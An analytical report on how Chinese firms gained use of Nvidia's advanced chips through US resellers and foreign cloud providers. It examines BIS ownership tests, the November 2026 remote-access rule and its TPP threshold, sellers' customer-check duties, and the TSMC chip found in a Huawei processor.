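The Supermicro and Megaspeed investigations concern suspected deception. Chinese companies have also used Nvidia's best chips through series of sales that needed no deception and may all have been lawful. Each seller could do every check the law required and still not learn who owned the next firm or who would use the chips.

### Aivres

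Nvidia → Aivres (California) → Megaspeed and Aolani (Malaysia) → Alibaba and ByteDance, which rent the computing power

Aivres builds servers around Nvidia chips in California. It was called Inspur Systems until 2023, when BIS put Aivres' Chinese parent group, Inspur, on the Entity List for allegedly seeking American technology for military supercomputers. BIS added some of Inspur's subsidiaries in 2025, but not Aivres. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that Nvidia's website lists Aivres as an "elite" partner, its highest tier.

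Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, more than $3 billion of it computers and equipment with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures come from trade records that the New York Times analysed for an investigation, which The Indian Express republished as *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America’s best AI chips*. The recipients included Megaspeed and Aolani, another cloud company in Malaysia. W.Media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) reported in March that Aolani would buy about 36,000 more chips from Aivres for ByteDance to use. Aolani said it was then operating about $100 million of hardware, 4% of the value of the planned $2.5 billion purchase.

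IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* cautions that the trade records do not prove anyone illegally transferred chips to China. If the servers stayed in Malaysia and ByteDance used them over a network, no chip reached China, and the rental mostly needed no licence under the rules at the time.

Nvidia and Aivres are both Californian companies, so a sale between them is not an export. Nvidia mainly had to ask whether Aivres was on the Entity List or was buying for a company that was, since US law forbids buying restricted products on a blacklisted company's behalf. Nvidia could accept a clean list search and an American address. Aivres then became the exporter and had to find out whether its Malaysian customers, or their ultimate parents, were headquartered in China.

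Nobody was required to ask whether the firm screening the customers had a stake in the result. Nvidia told the New York Times that it does not support diverted products, and that it sells to well-known partners who work with it to keep all sales within the export rules. For sales through Aivres, Nvidia is therefore relying on the customer checks of a company whose parent group is blacklisted. Aivres may do these checks well. It is an American company that American prosecutors can easily reach, so it has a stronger reason to obey the rules than many foreign resellers do. Federal officials have begun looking into its business, but it is unclear how far they have got. Aivres and Inspur did not respond to the newspaper.

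### INF Tech

Nvidia → Aivres (California) → Indosat (Indonesia) → INF Tech (Shanghai), which rents the computing power

INF Tech is a start-up that develops AI for finance and health care. Its founder, Qi Yuan, is a US citizen, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai and a former senior scientist at Alibaba. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF had gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. Aivres had sold them to the telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison as 32 racks of 72 chips each, for about $100 million. According to ServerNews' *Китайская INF Tech обошла санкции США на доступ к ИИ-чипам NVIDIA Blackwell*, a Russian account of the report, the deal closed in mid-2024, only after Indosat had found INF as the customer.

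PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* wrongly describes the chips as making their way to China. The racks are in a Jakarta data centre, and Indosat says INF has no physical access to them.

Aivres had to confirm that Indosat was not on the Entity List and did not have a Chinese parent. That was easy, because Indosat is Indonesia's second-largest telecoms operator, with almost 100 million mobile customers. Indosat had also signed up as an Nvidia cloud partner in 2024, according to TelecomTV's *Indosat taps Nvidia for AI muscle*, so both the buyer and the seller were Nvidia partners.

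Indosat had to ask much less about INF, which was not on the Entity List. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports that lawyers called the arrangement completely legal. INF could use the chips without a licence because Indosat had bought the racks. If INF had bought them and put them in the same building, the exporter would have needed a licence, because INF is headquartered in Shanghai.

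So at the time of the deal nobody had to ask whether a Chinese company would be the main user, although Indosat already knew. If Aivres shipped the racks after 13 May 2025, BIS's new red flag about a data centre's Chinese users would have given it reason to ask. Aivres could probably still have gone ahead after finding that the work was not for weapons or military intelligence. BIS has expected exporters to obtain a foreign data centre's customer checks only since November 2026.

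Some US officials dislike such arrangements even when they are legal, because a Chinese company could turn a commercial AI project to military use. INF says it has no connection with military research and complies with US law. Indosat says its American and Chinese customers all go through the same approval process. This reveals little about INF unless the process covers what customers will do with the chips.

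Nvidia has kept working with Indosat. In August 2026 the two companies, with Nokia and Ooredoo Group, announced a venture that aims to build a gigawatt of AI capacity, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indosat launches Zankore by Indosat to serve Asia-Pacific’s AI demand* (2026).

### RiCloud AI

Nvidia → RiCloud AI (California) → Agencia Comercial Spirits (Taiwan) → users unknown

RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose, was an Nvidia partner by December 2025, about ten weeks after it was incorporated. It has since become a "preferred" partner, which gives it priority access to advanced chips. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is headquartered in Shenzhen and listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

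RiCloud was ten weeks old, so it had almost no history to check. In an export, its age alone would have raised BIS's red flag for customers that never received advanced chips before October 2022. But a sale inside the United States is not an export, so Nvidia could accept a Californian registration and a list search that found no match. Any further checks depended on Nvidia's own partner programme. Nvidia has not answered CBS News' questions about what background checks it made.

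Anyone who checked Yuxing as well as RiCloud would have found that Yuxing's chief executive, Cong Yu, has a degree from a university run by the Chinese military. Yuxing's chairman, Li Qiang, previously chaired Global Switch, a data-centre firm that Australia's defence department dropped in 2024 over security concerns. Neither fact is evidence of wrongdoing, and the US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of any.

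In 2026 RiCloud signed a $120 million deal to lease 300 servers to an odder customer, a small Taiwanese whisky importer called Agencia Comercial Spirits. The lease would cost about 197 times Agencia's 2025 net income of $609,000. RedState's *The Nvidia Scandal Just Took Another Disturbing Turn* (2026), a partisan commentary, describes the deal as a nonbinding letter of intent, so Agencia may never have received any servers.

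A whisky importer leasing AI servers resembles BIS's example of a bakery ordering lasers. Agencia did have an explanation, because it had announced in February that it was looking for opportunities outside whisky. CBS News also reports that Li became Agencia's chairman, so he apparently chaired both the lessee and the lessor's parent. A lender or supplier would have been badly mistaken to treat RiCloud's approval of Agencia as independent.

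The servers' location would determine whether anyone had to ask who would finally use them. If they stayed in the United States, RiCloud would export nothing, and no rule in force required it to identify Agencia's customers. The cloud rule that BIS proposed in 2024 would at least have made RiCloud identify Agencia and its owners. If someone shipped the servers to Taiwan, the exporter would have to ask about the end user. The exporter might also need a licence because RiCloud, the lessor, has a parent in Shenzhen.

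### Three ownership tests

The oldest test is whether the customer is named on the Entity List. BIS applied a listing to the named company and its branches, but not to a "legally distinct" subsidiary. BIS later conceded in the Federal Register (2025) that a listed company could get around this by setting up new companies. Aivres passes this test because no entry names it.

A list's usefulness also depends on how often the agency adds to it. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that BIS had added nobody for ten months, the longest gap in 18 years. Six current and former officials told the newspaper that the Commerce Department no longer wanted to pursue cases involving China or Nvidia. A White House official replied that the administration had the most rigorous export controls in modern history.

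The second test is ownership by listed companies. Under BIS's Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, the restrictions extend to any foreign company that listed companies together own at least 50% of, directly or indirectly. In BIS's example, listed companies A and B own 35% and 15% of company C. Their stakes add up to 50%, so the rule covers C. If C in turn owns half of company D, the rule covers D as well. Multiplying the stakes would give A and B only

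50% × 50% = 25%

of D, and an exporter who worked it out that way would wrongly clear the sale.

This rule requires exporters to work out what percentage a listed owner holds, and BIS can hold them liable even for honest mistakes. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) concludes that nobody can comply without ownership information up to the ultimate owners.

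Court filings describe Aivres as an indirect subsidiary of IEIT Systems, a Chinese company in the Inspur group. PC Gamer reports that Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent, while ServerNews reports that Inspur owns a third of Aivres itself. A one-third stake is too small to meet this test on its own. But if IEIT is itself on the list, under its present name or an earlier one, its subsidiaries abroad are covered whatever Inspur's share. An exporter would therefore have to look up every company in the ownership chain, not only the one at the top.

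BIS's 50% rule covers only foreign companies, so it does not apply to Aivres, a US company. The National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* confirms that a US company is exempt even when a listed company owns half or more of it. KAYTUS, a Singapore company that a Hewlett Packard Enterprise lawsuit links to Inspur, would not have this exemption.

Exporters do not currently have to apply this test, because BIS has extended the rule's suspension, part of a trade truce with China, to 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS has not changed the rule's substance, so the rule will return in the same form unless BIS acts again.

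The third test is where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirms that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, such as China. This applies whether or not the parent is on any list.

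Aivres fails this test because IEIT and Inspur are both Chinese. An exporter would need a licence to send Blackwell servers to an Aivres warehouse in Malaysia, but Nvidia can deliver the same chips to Aivres in California without one.

| Company | Named on the Entity List | At least half owned by listed companies (test suspended) | Own or ultimate parent's headquarters in China |
|---|---|---|---|
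| Inspur Group | Yes | Already listed by name | Yes |
| Aivres | No | Exempt as a US company | Yes |
| RiCloud AI | No | Exempt as a US company | Yes |
| INF Tech | No | No listed owner reported | Yes |
| Indosat | No | No listed owner reported | No |

A customer can also fail the second test and pass the third. Suppose a listed company in Dubai owns half of a Malaysian data centre. The data centre isn't on any list itself, and neither company is headquartered in an embargoed country, so only the Affiliates Rule would apply.

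A file marked "screened, no match" is therefore nearly useless to another firm unless it names both the test and the company tested. The note would be true of Aivres, RiCloud and INF Tech if the seller had searched only the Entity List. Indosat passes all three tests, but another firm cannot learn anything about INF Tech from that.

A customer's "headquarters" can mean its own or its ultimate parent's. Nvidia used to report sales by the customer's billing address and switched to headquarters in November 2025. Under the new method, companies headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion more of its 2024 billings than under the old one. But CBS News reports that purchases by RiCloud, which has a Chinese parent, still count as American. If so, Nvidia's accounts use the customer's own headquarters, while BIS's test uses the ultimate parent's.

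### How a correct answer goes out of date

A seller that approved Inspur Systems in 2022 could have searched the list for its new name, "Aivres", every day since without finding a match. The seller's old file would have been more useful than those searches because it contained the name "Inspur". An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis told the New York Times that Aivres had the same servers, employees and offices as Inspur. The list also gives addresses, but those can change too. Within days of being listed in 2023, Inspur registered its main business in China at a building down the road. Recording a customer's company registration number would help a little, because the number normally stays the same when the name changes.

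Searching for former names does not help when a company is new. Maginfra, a state-owned firm created in China in 2025, imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months. The prices of more than 1,500 of them were consistent with high-end AI machines, though the records do not identify the chips. Maginfra has no direct link to Inspur on paper, but The New York Times found that its office is down the street from Inspur's headquarters and that people who had worked for Inspur filed many of its patents. A list search and the 50% test would both miss links like these. The headquarters test would catch Maginfra because it is in China. In 2026 the US government nevertheless approved a licence for it to receive H200s, a less powerful Nvidia chip. Maginfra did not respond to the newspaper.

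A customer's ownership can change without any visible sign. Suppose two listed companies own 30% and 15% of a customer when a seller checks it. The total is 45%, so the customer passes the 50% test. If the second company then buys another 5%, the customer fails, even though its name, address and directors are the same. The National Law Review advises sellers to consider contracts that require notice of a change of control. Nobody has gained control in this example, so the contract would also need to require notice of smaller share sales.

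Even a duty to report ownership changes would not help when BIS adds an existing shareholder to the list, because the customer's ownership has not changed. The seller has to keep the owners' names and search the list for them again. If it searches once a year, and listings are equally likely at any time, a new listing will go unnoticed for six months on average. Searching just before each shipment is much safer.

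Uncertainty about the law can also leave a seller's customer file incomplete. BIS introduced the headquarters test in November 2023. In January 2025 it moved the test into the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide. That May it announced that it would not enforce the new rule, so exporters could reasonably wonder whether the headquarters test still applied. A year later, BIS said that it did. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that this potential loophole may have led companies to export top chips to Chinese firms' units abroad. A seller that approved a customer during that year may never have recorded where the customer's parent company had its headquarters.

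Until further notice, BIS is letting "bona fide" data centre operators that otherwise comply with the rules keep using chips that arrived in the meantime. But *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) points out that BIS did not define "bona fide". A lender or cloud customer that depends on such a data centre therefore can't be sure that the exemption covers the data centre, or how long it will last.

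## The US remote-access rule of November 2026

INF Tech needed no licence for the Blackwell chips in Jakarta because it rented them, and BIS had long held that renting out computing power is not an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this view to a BIS advisory opinion of January 2009, which the agency reaffirmed in 2014. This view left a large gap in export controls on AI chips, since most buyers want only the chips' computing power.

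BIS had known about the gap for years. In October 2023 it asked the public how it should deal with infrastructure as a service, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023). In May 2025 it said that supplying chips to a cloud company that trains AI models for Chinese firms was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence use. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) adds that BIS threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List if they trained models that could support such uses. Most of the industry believed that ordinary commercial rental still needed no licence.

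The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it took effect at once while the agency collected comments. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to the press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Besides addressing remote access, the rule tightens the controls on chip foundries and abolishes a programme for approving foreign data centres. Its most important part for customer checks is section 744.24, which it adds to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

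### The threshold in section 744.24

A seller of advanced AI chips, or of servers that contain them, now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States. Chips in an American data centre have not been exported, so the rule's text does not cover computing power rented from one, as an analysis in the National Law Review (2026) points out.

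TPP is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. It is twice the number of multiply-and-add operations the chip can perform in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion of these operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832.

"Aggregate TPP" is the sum over all the chips in a group. The National Law Review analysis converts the threshold into hardware:

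| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This is a low threshold. The 758 H100s needed to reach it draw roughly one megawatt, at about 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server. That is a tenth of the size at which BIS had wanted sellers to examine a data centre more closely. A customer running 757 H100s continuously would need more than ten years to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold. The 36,000 B200s that Aolani planned to buy for ByteDance total about 1.3 billion TPP, or 108 times the threshold.

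TPP also measures speed, not total computing done. A company that rents 700 H100s all year stays below the threshold, while one that rents 800 for a week appears to exceed it.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings, because BIS adds up access across "linked data centers", sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that BIS has not clearly settled whether an operator must also add up access by different customers, and advises companies to measure TPP across all their customers. For example, three unrelated Chinese companies that each rent 300 H100s at one site would have 4.7 million TPP each, but 14.2 million together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced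 AI Chips* (2026) recommends a separate running total for each customer group, and a cautious operator would keep both kinds of total.

### Access "to or for" a restricted company

Section 744.24 covers access that a data centre provides "to or for" a restricted company, and BIS reads "for" broadly. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS includes in the preamble access by an unrestricted customer that trains a model for a Chinese company, takes part in such training, or provides models to a Chinese company.

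The last of these could matter a lot. A Singaporean developer might rent 2,000 H100s, use them to build a translation model, and sell the model to hundreds of companies, one of them in Shanghai. The data centre's operator probably doesn't know that the Shanghai company is a customer. A strict reading might count the whole cluster as access for that company, while a more sensible one would count only the part that serves it, but Holland & Knight and the other law firms do not report any method for working out that part. Under either reading, anyone checking whether the threshold applies now has to ask what the customer sells and to whom.

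A licence can also become necessary after the chips are delivered. If a data centre later starts giving a restricted company access above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, even though the machines stay where they are. The operator then needs a licence, whether or not it took part in the original import. Sellers who ship without a licence have to warn their buyers of this. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a notice stating that such use will require a licence and that whoever puts the hardware to that use must get it. Katten adds that the notice must be in writing and must mention BIS's know-your-customer guidance. An operator that has received such a notice would find it hard to claim ignorance of the rule.

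BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and posts. The customer must use the computing power "exclusively" for such a system, and the system must not generate new text, images or other content. The supplier has to send BIS a report that names the customer and gives the TPP and the checks made. The same chips can also train a language model, and a cloud provider usually can't see what its customers run, so it will mostly have to take the customer's word about how they are used. Katten also found that the preamble seems to contradict the rule on this exception, because it gives operators who serve recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence.

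The 90-day period is the general deadline for existing arrangements. A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by then is not enough, and that BIS did not define "significant volume" for this purpose. BIS will consider applications case by case. In May, BIS had let operators with large Chinese customers carry on "until further notice", but they now face the February deadline. The deadline also matters to their lenders, because a data centre that loses its main tenant may be unable to repay its loan.

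### The 50% reading and the five countries

BIS also announced how it reads an older section, 744.23, which since 2023 has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" that fails the headquarters test. Most companies took the phrase to mean a buyer or recipient. BIS now says it always included a restricted company that directly or indirectly paid for the chips, or that was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing power.

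The two sections apply to different arrangements. The examples below assume H100 chips and a single Chinese group that rents all its capacity directly:

| Chips in the data centre | Chips the group rents | Aggregate TPP | Share of the data centre | Licence under 744.24 | Licence under 744.23, as BIS reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 1.9 million | 60% | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | 10% | Yes | No |
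| 10,000 | 700 | 11.1 million | 7% | No | No |

A seller who checks only the 12 million threshold would therefore miss the first case.

Companies that relied on the common reading now face a difficult choice, because BIS advises anyone who violated section 744.23 to submit a voluntary self-disclosure. Disclosing more or less concedes BIS's reading, but a company that doesn't disclose may face a larger penalty if BIS turns out to be right. INF Tech's arrangement with Indosat is one uncertain case. Lawyers had considered it legal, but on BIS's reading the exporter might have needed a licence if INF used more than half of the data centre's computing power. It isn't obvious whether "the data centre" means the whole building or only the 32 racks.

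The agency's history makes its reading hard to accept. When BIS introduced the words "for an entity" in October 2023, it was still asking for comments on how to address cloud services. If the words already covered a cloud customer with more than half the computing power, BIS had an obvious chance to say so in that request. The National Law Review analysis mocks the idea that the prohibition was there all along, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements "contestable". BIS's best argument is the wording itself. If a server maker ships racks that a Chinese company has already agreed to rent in full, the shipment could reasonably be described as being for that company.

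Sellers now also need a licence to ship the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion, whoever will use them. This requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports each month's transactions to BIS. This exclusion leaves the other controls in place, including the headquarters test that Aivres fails.

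BIS will therefore receive an application before the chips ship for most sales to these five countries. It can compare what different sellers report about the same buyer, which no single seller could do. But an application is presumably based largely on what the buyer told the seller, so a false customer list could mislead both the seller and BIS.

### Does the seller have to test the data centre's checks?

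A chip seller doesn't normally know who rents computing power from the data centre it supplies. Under Note 3 to section 744.24, a seller that wants to show it lacked "knowledge" is expected to "obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about the data centre's own customer checks. The information must cover whether any of the data centre's customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled by persons in China or another restricted country. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, BIS treats that as a red flag that "presumptively" gives the seller knowledge, unless the seller resolves it before going ahead.

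When a data centre tells a seller nothing about its customers, BIS now presumes that the seller knows of wrongdoing. This reverses BIS's earlier default. It also treats an honest data centre that promised its customers confidentiality, or never collected the information, the same as one that is hiding something. The honest data centre can at least fix this by collecting the information or changing its contracts.

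Lawyers differ somewhat in how they describe what the seller must obtain. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer refers to the data centre's screening practices, including its procedures for identifying owners. According to the National Law Review analysis, the seller must collect the actual screening and be able to hand it to BIS. The practical difference is large, because a data centre could describe its procedures in full without naming a single customer. The second reading fits the note better, because a description of procedures can't show whether any customer has a Chinese owner.

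Neither reading clearly obliges the seller to test the information it receives. "Obtain" and "be able to provide" describe holding a file. The information must be "sufficient to verify compliance", which is the nearest thing to a standard of quality, but BIS has not explained what would be sufficient. The rule's summary also calls for "robust due diligence", which is equally open to interpretation. The safest conclusion is that a seller must obtain the file, read it and follow up anything suspicious in it. If the file shows that a customer's parent company is in Beijing and nobody opens it, BIS could well argue that the seller consciously disregarded a known fact.

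Section 744.24 applies only to a seller with "knowledge". If a data centre gives the seller a convincing file that omits its Chinese customer, and the seller has no other reason for suspicion, the seller probably needed no licence under this section. The data centre knows its own customer, so it has broken the rule if the access exceeds the threshold. A customer may also lie to the data centre, for instance by naming a false parent company. The seller and the data centre may then both hold complete files, and neither may have the knowledge that would make it liable.

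Note 3 puts much more pressure on a data centre that won't answer than on one that lies convincingly. A seller who files the data centre's results without testing them stops none of the prohibited customers the data centre missed.

The file may still be useful in other ways. A data centre that lists its customers in writing before each sale creates evidence against itself if the list is false. BIS can ask two server makers for the files they received from the same data centre and see whether they match. The seller can also make some simple checks. For example, if the customers in the file use 300 chips in total and the data centre is ordering 5,000 more, either the list is incomplete or the data centre hasn't yet found customers for the new chips.

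The threshold makes thorough testing more practical by limiting how many customers need to be checked. In a data centre with 5,000 H100s, at most six customers can each have 758 or more. A seller could look up who owns those customers in company registries, starting from their registration numbers rather than from the data centre's conclusions. The errors in this second check would be at least partly independent of the data centre's. The check would not cover several smaller restricted customers, if BIS adds them together, or a customer who rents part of its capacity through a reseller.

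### Seven hundred chips and a hundred more

Suppose a data centre in Europe has 5,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to a Chinese group. The group has access to

700 × 15,832 = 11.1 million TPP,

which is below the threshold, and its share of the data centre is far below half. The data centre needs no licence. It also rents 100 chips to a reseller, which rents them to a company in Dubai. The Dubai company belongs to the same Chinese group, whose total is therefore

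800 × 15,832 = 12.7 million TPP,

and the threshold is crossed by about 670,000.

| Firm | What it knows already | What it would have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | From the file: the group rents 700 chips and a reseller rents 100 | Which customers are resellers, and whom they serve |
| Data centre | The size of both accounts | Who rents from the reseller, and who the ultimate parent is |
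| Reseller | The Dubai company's name, and perhaps its parent | What else the parent rents from the data centre |
| Chinese group | Everything | Nothing |

Of the three suppliers, the data centre was the best placed to suspect that the Chinese group was behind the reseller. It knew that the group could add only 57 chips before crossing the threshold, and that it had itself rented 100 chips to the reseller, whose customers it couldn't see. Those facts don't amount to knowledge that the group was behind the reseller, but they are a good reason to ask. The chip seller could have noticed the same thing from a complete file. But if the file described the reseller simply as a company with European owners, the seller might have marked it as acceptable, because the note covers the owners of the data centre's customers and the reseller's owners were fine.

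The reseller knew the missing name but may have had no duty to pass it on. WilmerHale reads the licence requirement as covering anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, and a firm that only resells access may not fit either description. In that case, the data centre would have to obtain the name by contract. Katten recommends contracts that prohibit resale to restricted companies and let the operator audit, suspend and terminate. An audit right helps only if the operator uses it, as Mossack Fonseca found with its right to request documents.

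A data centre that can't get the names could count all capacity with unidentified users as its largest restricted customer's. Here the total would be 800 chips, so the data centre would have to identify the reseller's customers, reduce the group's allocation or apply for a licence. If the group had rented only 600 chips, the total would have been 700, and the reseller's customers would not have mattered for this threshold.

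This method works only within one operator's network. If the group rents 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres, it has 7,000 in total but apparently stays below the threshold at each one. Egan and Heim's threshold had the same weakness, mainly for work that a customer can divide into many smaller jobs.

### Refusing clouds with Chinese customers

Nvidia had begun to limit its customers' Chinese business before BIS acted. According to a Financial Times report cited in TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*, Nvidia's sales staff told foreign cloud companies in the summer of 2026 that they must earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. The condition applied worldwide, but only to future deals. Nvidia gave it verbally, so a lender or server maker checking whether a cloud company had met it would have had no document to ask for.

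CNBC described the condition differently, as a refusal to sell to companies that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese customers. A company could meet one version of the condition and fail the other. Suppose a cloud company rents 600 chips to Chinese customers at $2 an hour and 400 to others at $3.50 (invented prices). It earns $1,200 an hour from Chinese customers and $1,400 from the others, so 54% of its revenue comes from outside China. But 60% of its computing power goes to Chinese customers, and if a single group rents all of that 60%, BIS's reading of section 744.23 would apply.

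After the announcement in November, firms that sell Nvidia chips went much further. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* reports, citing two people who spoke to CNBC, that they told neoclouds they would not sell to any company that rents even part of its capacity to Chinese firms. Some sellers also seemed to be looking for new buyers for chips originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers. Nvidia and BIS did not immediately comment. These accounts come from a few anonymous sources, and it is unclear how many sellers have adopted the policy.

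Nvidia's manufacturing partners told their clients that month about a halt to shipments in Southeast Asia. Four of the five countries for which sellers now need a licence are in that region, so sellers without one may have had to stop shipping there.

The sellers' refusals go well beyond what the rule requires. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent eight of them to a Chinese start-up and use up about 1% of the threshold in section 744.24, but under the sellers' reported policy it would lose its supply of chips. Large arrangements can also be lawful if they have a licence or are for a recommender system.

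The sellers' caution makes commercial sense. Suppose a server maker earns 5% on a $50 million order, or $2.5 million, and would have to pay twice the value of the goods, $100 million, if BIS found a violation. The sale is then worth making only if the chance of that penalty is below about 2.4%. A seller can hardly be that sure about a foreign data centre's customers, especially when BIS has not defined "sufficient information". The seller loses little by refusing if another buyer is waiting for the chips. The neocloud and its lawful Chinese customers bear the loss. One Singaporean cloud provider told the Financial Times that even the milder 51% condition would "definitely hurt business" if Nvidia enforced it strictly.

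Under a complete ban on Chinese customers, the seller no longer has to add up TPP, because a single Chinese customer is enough to breach the ban. But it still has to find out who owns every customer, which is the hard part. If the seller accepts a statement that there are no Chinese customers, it is relying on the data centre's promise instead of its checks, and the data centre now has more to gain from making that promise. A neocloud that used to list a Chinese customer openly now has a reason to move it behind a reseller, or to stop asking resellers questions. On the evidence so far, the policy looks more like a way to avoid a whole class of customers than a way to check customers better. That could change if sellers demand the customer-check files and test them.

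The policy may also increase chip smuggling, so tighter control over remote users could mean weaker control over the chips themselves. The National Law Review analysis points out that a Chinese company had less reason to smuggle chips while it could rent them, apparently lawfully. TechRadar reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that sells for about $600,000 abroad went for about $2.8 million in China in October 2026, before the rule took effect. If renting becomes harder, that price could rise further, increasing the reward for deceiving a seller.

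### Whether BIS had the authority

BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. Its legal case is strongest for new sales, because the agency has long required licences for goods that would not otherwise need them when the seller knows of a dangerous end use. The case for later changes of use is also reasonable, because the EAR already defined a transfer within a country to include a change in how an item is used, and BIS can argue that it is regulating the chip rather than the service.

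WilmerHale doubts whether that argument covers everything in the rule. Under existing arrangements, nobody is shipping anything and the use may not have changed. The firm also notes that BIS doesn't identify the prohibition that the February licences would release an operator from. To the extent that BIS is requiring a licence to provide computing power itself, it is also departing from its own 2009 advice. It could lawfully change that advice, but only within the powers Congress has given it.

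The Remote Access Security Act would probably settle much of this dispute. Congress described the bill as expanding the authority to control remote access to technologies such as AI chips through cloud services. BIS's earlier support for the bill weakens its position somewhat, but isn't decisive, because an agency may also want Congress to confirm authority it believes it already has.

Singh reports in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* that the House of Representatives has passed the bill but the Senate has not. Nvidia has warned its customers that the bill would give the government broader control over access to cloud services and could expose cloud providers and their customers to legal action. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. BIS is accepting comments on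 its own rule until 19 January, and data centres with large Chinese customers will need their licences four weeks later.

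## Chip foundries: the approved checkers of the 2025 rule

BIS has been much more specific with chip foundries than with data centres, for which it has not defined what makes a customer file "sufficient". Since January 2025 it has let foundries accept statements about a chip from companies it lists, and in some cases it has prescribed the calculation behind those statements. It did this after chips made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, turned up in a product of the Chinese company Huawei.

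### A chip made for Sophgo

In autumn 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor that combines several pieces of silicon in one package, and found that one of them came from TSMC. US export controls cover foreign-made chips produced with American technology. TSMC said it had obeyed them and had supplied nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the 2020 restrictions and had never launched the 910B.

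Unnamed sources said the chip matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, according to a Reuters report carried by the South China Morning Post. TechSpot repeats an allegation, also from Reuters, that Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC. Sophgo denied any business ties with Huawei. In January 2025 the US government put Sophgo on the same blacklist as Huawei, Taiwan News reports.

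TSMC knew who had placed the order, the manufacturing process, the chip's size and how many it was making. Sophgo specialises in AI processors, so its order for one would not have looked odd. Lennart Heim, co-author of the 2023 proposal for customer checks in the cloud, put the number of matching chips at about three million over several years, according to Mezha. TSMC might have asked who was buying so many from Sophgo, but an order doesn't show who designed the chip.

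The chip's performance was also hard to judge. BIS later acknowledged that a foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and that performance is hard to work out even from the file. In 2023, BIS had told foundries to treat more than 50 billion transistors, combined with high-bandwidth memory (fast memory packaged beside the processor), as a red flag. It then found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the control threshold, so a designer could have avoided this flag by staying below 50 billion.

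TSMC wrote in its annual report that its role "inherently limits its visibility" into who ends up using its chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025).

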